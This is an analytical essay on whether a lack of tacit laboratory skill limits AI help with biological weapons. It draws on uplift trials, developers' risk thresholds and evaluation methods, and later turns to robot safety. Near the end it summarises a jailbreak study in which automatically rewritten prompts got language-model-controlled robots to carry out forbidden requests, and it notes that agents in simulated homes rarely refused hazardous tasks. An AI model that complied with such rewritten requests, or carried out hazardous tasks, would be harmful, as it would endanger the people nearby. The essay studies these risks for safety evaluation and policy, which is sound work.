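Brent and McKelvey are nevertheless right that anyone who calls a model safe because its users lack hands-on skill has to provide the evidence. That assessment depends on three factual claims: that the work needs the skill, that the users don't have it, and that the model can't help them get it. The history of state programmes gives some support to the first claim and hardly any to the other two.

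### Skills that take weeks and skills that take years

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four others (2026) object to the term “tacit knowledge” because people use it both for simple techniques that a beginner can learn in weeks and for expert judgement that takes years. Using one name for both, they argue, makes all tacit knowledge look as difficult as the hardest kind. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a defence.

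They order skills by how long people take to learn them, whereas Collins orders them by what keeps people from writing them down. The two orders can differ a great deal. A manual skill may be hard to describe but take only a few days' practice to learn. The use of a fatty film in the sapphire experiment took one sentence to explain, yet laboratories outside Moscow went years without getting the result. How long a skill takes to learn therefore depends on whether someone is there to explain the missing step. Two learning times for each skill, one with a good adviser and one without, would help in making forecasts about AI.

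Jia and colleagues support their argument with figures on how common laboratory training is. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Basic laboratory work can't require rare talent if so many people learn it.

But nearly all of these people had teachers, working equipment and classmates who had made the same mistake the week before. Collins would expect them to learn under those conditions. The figures show that basic skill is widespread, but not that someone can acquire it alone from a screen. The novices in Cambridge who learned to grow cells without any scientist to ask are better evidence for that. So are the amateurs whom the essay also mentions, although many of them belong to community laboratories where they can ask for help.

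The number of graduates is also a poor guide to how many people can carry out the hardest steps. Jia and colleagues would presumably agree, since they put expert judgement in a separate category, but they answer that the hard skills may not be the ones that matter. Checking this in public would mean working out which skills an attacker could do without, so responsible people can't openly debate the most important factual claim in the dispute.

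Even general claims about how easy these weapons are to make can do harm. Egert notes in the roundtable that a leader of al-Qaeda said the group had become interested in them because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern. For this reason, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wanted officials to talk more about the difficulties. A government that followed her advice would still need a private assessment that was not written to discourage anyone.

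If basic training is common, as the figures suggest, complete novices may not be the greatest concern, a point neither side emphasises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have much of the somatic skill and know what a failed experiment looks like. The tacit knowledge they lack may be mainly relational, the kind a well-read adviser is most likely to supply.

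### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies which kind of tacit knowledge it means. This table lists the main positions, the kind in Collins's classification that each one concerns, and the evidence from harmless work that could count against it.

| Who | What they mostly mean by tacit knowledge | Nearest of Collins's kinds | What would count against them |
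|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie and Spinardi | Designers' judgement, which senior people pass on to junior ones | Collective | New teams regularly do as well from documents alone |
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Know-how that belongs to particular teams and places | Relational and collective | Well-documented work moves between sites without trouble |
| Brent and McKelvey | Whatever people can't easily put into words | Relational, once someone has broken the work into parts | People with excellent written guidance keep failing where people with a colleague succeed |
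| Jia and colleagues | A range from routine technique to expert judgement | All three | Beginners without teachers take years over the routine part |

MacKenzie and Spinardi could be right about collective judgement in large laboratories while Jia and colleagues are right about basic technique. These are different kinds of knowledge, so an official who quoted MacKenzie and Spinardi to dismiss Jia and colleagues would be using the wrong evidence.

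But the two sides disagree about how new tools change the skill a task requires. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that is now routine in biology. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and today a user only needs to learn to use the machine. On this view, a list of tacit skills from the 1980s will overstate how hard the same work is now.

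Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this reasoning treats technology as a "black box" that anyone can use. In a 2024 interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she extended the objection to AI, arguing that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. The bread machine is a small example, because it still left so much to its owner. Both can be right about a single tool, because PCR machines removed one skill but left their users to plan the experiment and interpret the result. They disagree about whether the total skill required falls. Someone could test this by giving two groups of beginners the same harmless project, one with the tools of 1990 and the other with today's, and comparing how many finished.

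AI is an unusual tool because it can also give advice about the other tools. Good advice may supply some of the new expertise that she says each tool requires. But if the advice is bad, as it often was for the novices in 2025, the user needs the expertise to judge that too. Models have improved since then, and the historical delays all occurred among people who had no such adviser. So even if the historians are right about why those programmes were slow, a government that expects the same number of years of warning today could be wrong.

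## What safety evaluations in biology and robotics can show

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone settles how much the need for unwritten skill protects against misuse. They base the decision partly on safety evaluations, which test whether the model could help somebody cause serious harm. For several years, evaluators in biology reasoned that a model can't help much with difficult laboratory work unless it knows the subject, so if it failed a written test on the subject, they could rule out that risk for the time being.

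A model that fails a test of necessary knowledge probably can't give dangerous help, but one that passes may not be able to either. In the same way, a learner who fails the theory part of a driving test isn't ready to drive, but one who passes may still be unable to park. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could give dangerous help. Suppose also that 95% of models that could give such help would pass the test, and that 60% of models that couldn't would pass too, because the questions cover only what is in print. If the model fails, the chance falls to 3%, and if it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. These numbers are invented, but for any test of necessary knowledge that is fairly easy to pass, a fail should change the evaluator's estimate much more than a pass.

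Even a failure is reassuring only if the test covers something the user would need from the model, the evaluators elicit the model's best performance, and the user lacks the knowledge being tested. A physicist building a TEA laser in 1971 already knew general physics, and would have gained a great deal from a model that failed a general physics examination but could supply the fact that the lead must be short.

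According to Luca Righetti's post for METR, companies had been able to rule out some risks because models did worse than experts on written biology tests. Models began to pass these tests in 2025 and now beat experts on most of them. A few tests stayed difficult for longer. On OpenAI's questions about errors in laboratory procedures, GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026, scored 43.8%, just above the median expert but below the experts' consensus answers.

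Once a model has passed, an evaluator who wants to call it safe needs a different reason. The evaluator can argue that the company's safeguards will block dangerous requests, or that the work takes hands-on skill that the test didn't cover and the user doesn't have. Safety assessments have therefore come to rely heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, which is why Brent and McKelvey warn of a false sense of security. Developers have had reason for some time to suspect that a model might be able to supply the missing skill, since Anthropic has described advanced models as a possible source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge about implementation".

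### What the developers' thresholds require

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace "scarce human expertise", so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

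Neither threshold has a separate criterion for hands-on skill, but CB-1 depends on it indirectly. People with a basic background would have to do the physical work themselves, so the model can help them succeed only if it makes up for the skills they lack or if the work turns out not to require those skills. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to determine with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed and applies the corresponding safeguards.

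That decision matters more for this subject than any test score. The largest novice trial had found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, and a company could have used the result to argue that its users' lack of practical skill was enough protection. Anthropic instead argues that its safeguards make the risk low, though not negligible. In February, it had called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift.

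Anthropic's assessments at CB-2 still rely on models lacking judgement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of how reliable its technical claims were, and that its mistakes often took expertise to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion, partly because that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses. In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge is mostly collective, because specialists learn what is promising and what is hopeless largely from one another.

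The evidence comes from written work and expert opinion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Biology experts who worked with it gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemistry experts, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. They disagreed so much that three other experts could easily have produced a different overall result.

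The November system card for Mythos 5.2 describes a 16-hour exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results. No plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only shallow relevance or overestimating how new a small variation was. Collins had made a similar prediction before these failures were seen, saying that models would not know which papers to ignore, whereas many appeals to tacit knowledge are made only after a failure.

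But the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A model can save people weeks while lacking a specialist's judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold and doubts that this method will predict a sudden improvement.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, also agrees with the verdict but finds the support thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological risk. The reviewers also suspect that one computer-based test understated the model's ability because its budget was too small. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model was limited to about $50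 worth of text, and the reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. Substitution is a reasonable main concern, but considering it alone assumes that a model has to succeed as a specialist would, and chess computers beat grandmasters without seeing the board as grandmasters do.

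The other leading developers define their thresholds in similar terms. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the next level, "Critical", by completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considers whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Both frameworks still require someone to judge how much good advice would help a person who has never done the work.

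### Five lessons from the novice trial

The first of five policy lessons Righetti drew from the Active Site trial is about timing. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, too little for an eight-week experiment. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick written tests still indicate anything about practical ability. This makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone may already have a copy.

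Righetti's second lesson is that skilled organisers are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading written tests. Estimates are $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology test. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model adds little once the participants are in place. Companies could also share the expense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of two funders of the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Developers can, however, rerun a written test on every new model, though Righetti points out that models now beat most tests within months.

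The third lesson is that many important questions need harder studies than a trial with novices. To test whether AI helps expert teams, researchers would have to recruit much busier people, define success for work nobody has done before, and supervise that work more carefully. Righetti wants pilot studies of this kind to begin now.

Fourth, trial results also need interpretation. A trial could underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other companies may take months to build the tools that make it most useful. Righetti recommends publishing methods in full and recording predictions beforehand, as the forecasters did for this trial.

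The last lesson is to build safeguards before a trial proves they are necessary. The filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that waited for proof would have to either delay a release or rely on a filter it had hardly tested. Anthropic followed this approach with CB-1. Building safeguards early is also the best response to uncertainty about tacit knowledge, because a company with working safeguards risks less if novices turn out to be more capable than it thought.

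### How far to trust uplift studies

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked at such trials more generally in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by RAND. They interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how much AI helps people, and identified nine threats to the results. The researchers' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

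One problem is that difficult work can usually succeed in several ways, but a manageable trial can test only one or two. An interviewee warned that finding no uplift with one method doesn't rule out uplift with others. The need for tacit knowledge offers limited reassurance for the same reason, because a skill that is essential to one method may be unnecessary in another, as the TEA laser made from banister rail showed.

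Other problems are specific to AI. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a company can change a model at any time without telling the researchers. One interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. People in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. People may also get much more out of a model after six months of practice. A trial measures how well they use AI now, but a regulator wants to know how well they will use it over the next few years.

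The interviewees suggested some straightforward remedies. Companies could guarantee access to a fixed version of the model, organisations could share a library of standard tasks, and participants could get an "amnesty" at the end to admit to cheating without penalty. But only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, and three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published. Outsiders often can't tell from a system card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they were answering questions or writing a plan.

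*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. It is a poor fit for a trial in which AI users had four successes and the other group had five.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small study at Los Alamos, argue that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test for a single yes-or-no effect. For questions about tacit knowledge, they are largely right. The most informative finding from the Active Site trial came from participants' notebooks, which showed that many novices who seemed clumsy had been following a bad plan. Policy has moved a little in the same direction. *Section 2*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card, explains that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether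 a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. However, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a detailed description of its effects isn't enough to settle that decision.

### People who already know their way around a laboratory

Results from novice trials are weak evidence about people with laboratory experience, because different things hold the two groups back. Suppose an experiment succeeds only if the plan is workable and the person carries it out properly, and a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 60%. If novices carry out a workable plan properly 10% of the time, their success rate rises from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about two would succeed without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If experienced people carry out a workable plan properly 80% of the time,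 the same model raises their success rate from 16% to 48%, or about 12 successes without the model and 37 with it in a trial of the same size.

These figures are invented, and the effect could be much smaller, because experienced people often have a workable plan already. If the model raised their chance of having one from 85% to 95%, their success rate would rise only from 68% to 76%. A null result among novices is compatible with either outcome, so it can't show that experienced users gain nothing.

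The published studies of experts measured written answers and plans. In early 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them had the internet, and some in each group also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the experts seemed to benefit more.

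Later models helped more clearly. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran two further uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and reported average scores of 0.64 for experts with a model and 0.37 for those with only the internet. That ratio of 1.7 isn't evidence of a decline from 1.97, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. The graders still found no fully workable plan.

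Nobody carried out these plans. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced scientists in the laboratory, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. The need for hands-on skill offers the least protection against experts, and the best-known laboratory trial deliberately excluded them.

An exercise in the Mythos 5.1 card hints at what such a trial might find. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The experts were slightly better at noticing technical details. For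 example, they saw that several of the resistance genes would act on connected pathways and might interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned.

So people from a neighbouring field could apparently make up most of the difference on paper, though five teams are too few to establish much. The same card reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others tended to carry them forward, which may explain why experience helps. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Much of a novice's difficulty may be in recognising bad advice, which a trained biologist finds far easier.

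### Laboratories that need no skilled hands

Automation could make hand skill irrelevant for novices as well. In an automated laboratory, machines move the samples, measure out the liquids and record the results. A cloud laboratory does this for customers who send their instructions over the internet. If an AI agent writes the instructions, reads the results and revises the next experiment, the user may never touch a pipette. This is another use of environmental control, here to replace a technician's manual skill.

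The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that giving AI agents access to biological tools could further reduce the expertise that advanced biology requires. It says agents may soon be able to coordinate longer stretches of work, from planning an experiment to interpreting the data. An agent and a biological tool may also have abilities together that neither shows when tested alone. A company that evaluates only its chatbot could therefore miss an ability that appears when somebody connects the chatbot to equipment.

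An automated laboratory still depends on tacit knowledge. Somebody has to load the machines, maintain them and notice when a result looks odd, and the laboratory works best on steps its engineers planned for. But the person who asks for the experiment no longer needs these skills, because the laboratory's staff supply them. The staff are also a safeguard, since they can question an order that makes no sense or looks dangerous. A fully automated laboratory would have fewer people to do this.

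Anyone who bases a safety argument on the difficulty of manual skills should therefore give its date and the equipment it assumes. The novices in Cambridge struggled in 2025 at an ordinary bench, and their results can't be used to estimate how someone would do who can order the same step from a machine. As such services spread, the results will become less reassuring, even if people's manual skills and the models' advice stay the same. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold already allows for this, because a model could reach it by running the equipment itself, without helping any human acquire a skill.

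### When a clumsy machine is the danger

A lack of tacit knowledge can make a robot dangerous, whereas it keeps people safe when it prevents a model from helping anyone grow a dangerous organism. A robot that can't tell how firmly to hold a full kettle, for example, can scald somebody. The rule-out inference therefore doesn't carry over to robotics, since a robot that fails a test of skill may be more dangerous in a kitchen than one that passes.

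Published safety tests for robots run by language models mostly examine whether the model recognises a dangerous instruction. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin et al., 2024) gave language-model agents 750 household tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) drew its questions from robots' camera images and hospital injury reports. The best system agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time when given a set of written rules that a model had helped to generate.

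In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts could get robots to carry out forbidden requests. They used a program that automatically rewrote each request until the model complied. It succeeded in every attempt on three systems: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog. The models tested are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the results do show that developers can't assume a chatbot will keep refusing forbidden requests when it controls a robot.

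Written tests of robot safety have the same weakness as written biology tests. They can show that a model is able to describe safe behavior, which is necessary, but not that it can move safely. A model may know from thousands of injury reports that a pan handle shouldn't stick out over the edge of a stove, and still leave one sticking out because it misjudged the distance.

Simulation gets closer to movement, but leaves out much of what makes a home dangerous. The agents in *SafeAgentBench* chose from 17 ready-made actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door. The software carried out each action, so no agent could squeeze a glass too hard or pour too fast. Simulators with more realistic physics, such as the one in which language models failed to load a washing machine, only approximate how cloth folds or a wet plate slips. In a real home, sensors also get dirty, commands arrive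 late, people walk into the room without warning, and toddlers move unpredictably.

A simulated home also contains only the hazards its designers thought of. A family may know that the third stair is loose or that the dog bolts when the doorbell rings, but nobody has written it down because everyone who lives there knows it. This is relational tacit knowledge, and a robot with a perfect score in simulation would still lack it. Simulated accidents can also overstate the danger, because a real robot may have a separate controller that stops the arm when it touches something unexpected. A good result in simulation shows that the robot avoids the hazards its designers included, and a developer needs records from real homes to learn how many they missed.

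### What would justify relying on missing skill

Anyone who bases a safety argument on tacit knowledge should specify which kind, because different kinds require different evidence. In biology, all of this evidence can come from harmless work.

| What people are supposed to lack | Evidence that would support relying on it | Evidence that would undercut it | The evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
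| Relational tacit knowledge | People with a current model keep getting stuck on details that an insider could state in a sentence | Models supply the missing details, or ask the question that brings them out | Models often gave novices wrong advice in 2025, but newer ones avoid several of the same mistakes |
| Somatic tacit knowledge | People with a sound plan and a good adviser still fail at the manual step, and no available machine can do it | Beginners learn the step from videos and practice, or equipment takes it over | More than half the novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, but 17 of the 29 with a workable cloning plan failed |
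| Collective tacit knowledge | One model after another misjudges what matters, even with up-to-date records | People from neighbouring fields who use a model produce work that experts can't tell from a specialist's | Mythos 5.2 still showed poor judgement, but general biologists using Mythos 5.1 nearly matched specialists on paper |

Relational knowledge is the weakest basis for reassurance. It protects only until somebody writes the detail down, and a company can't know whether a thesis or forum post in its model's training data already contains it. Developers also work hard to make their models ask better questions, which would bring such details out.

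Somatic knowledge gives somewhat more protection, but mainly against people with no training, no time to practise and no access to automated equipment. An evaluator who relies on this protection has to show that the people of concern lack all three. The 17 failures are evidence that some manual steps are hard for beginners, but they don't show whether those steps are hard for a laboratory technician, who does such work every day.

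The case for collective knowledge is the most interesting, because the same complaints about judgement have appeared in system cards for several models in a row while their other abilities improved. But the complaints come from small groups of experts who graded written plans. A model also doesn't need a specialist's judgement if the user has it, so poor judgement in Mythos 5.2 casts more doubt on whether it could replace a leading scientist than on whether it could help one.
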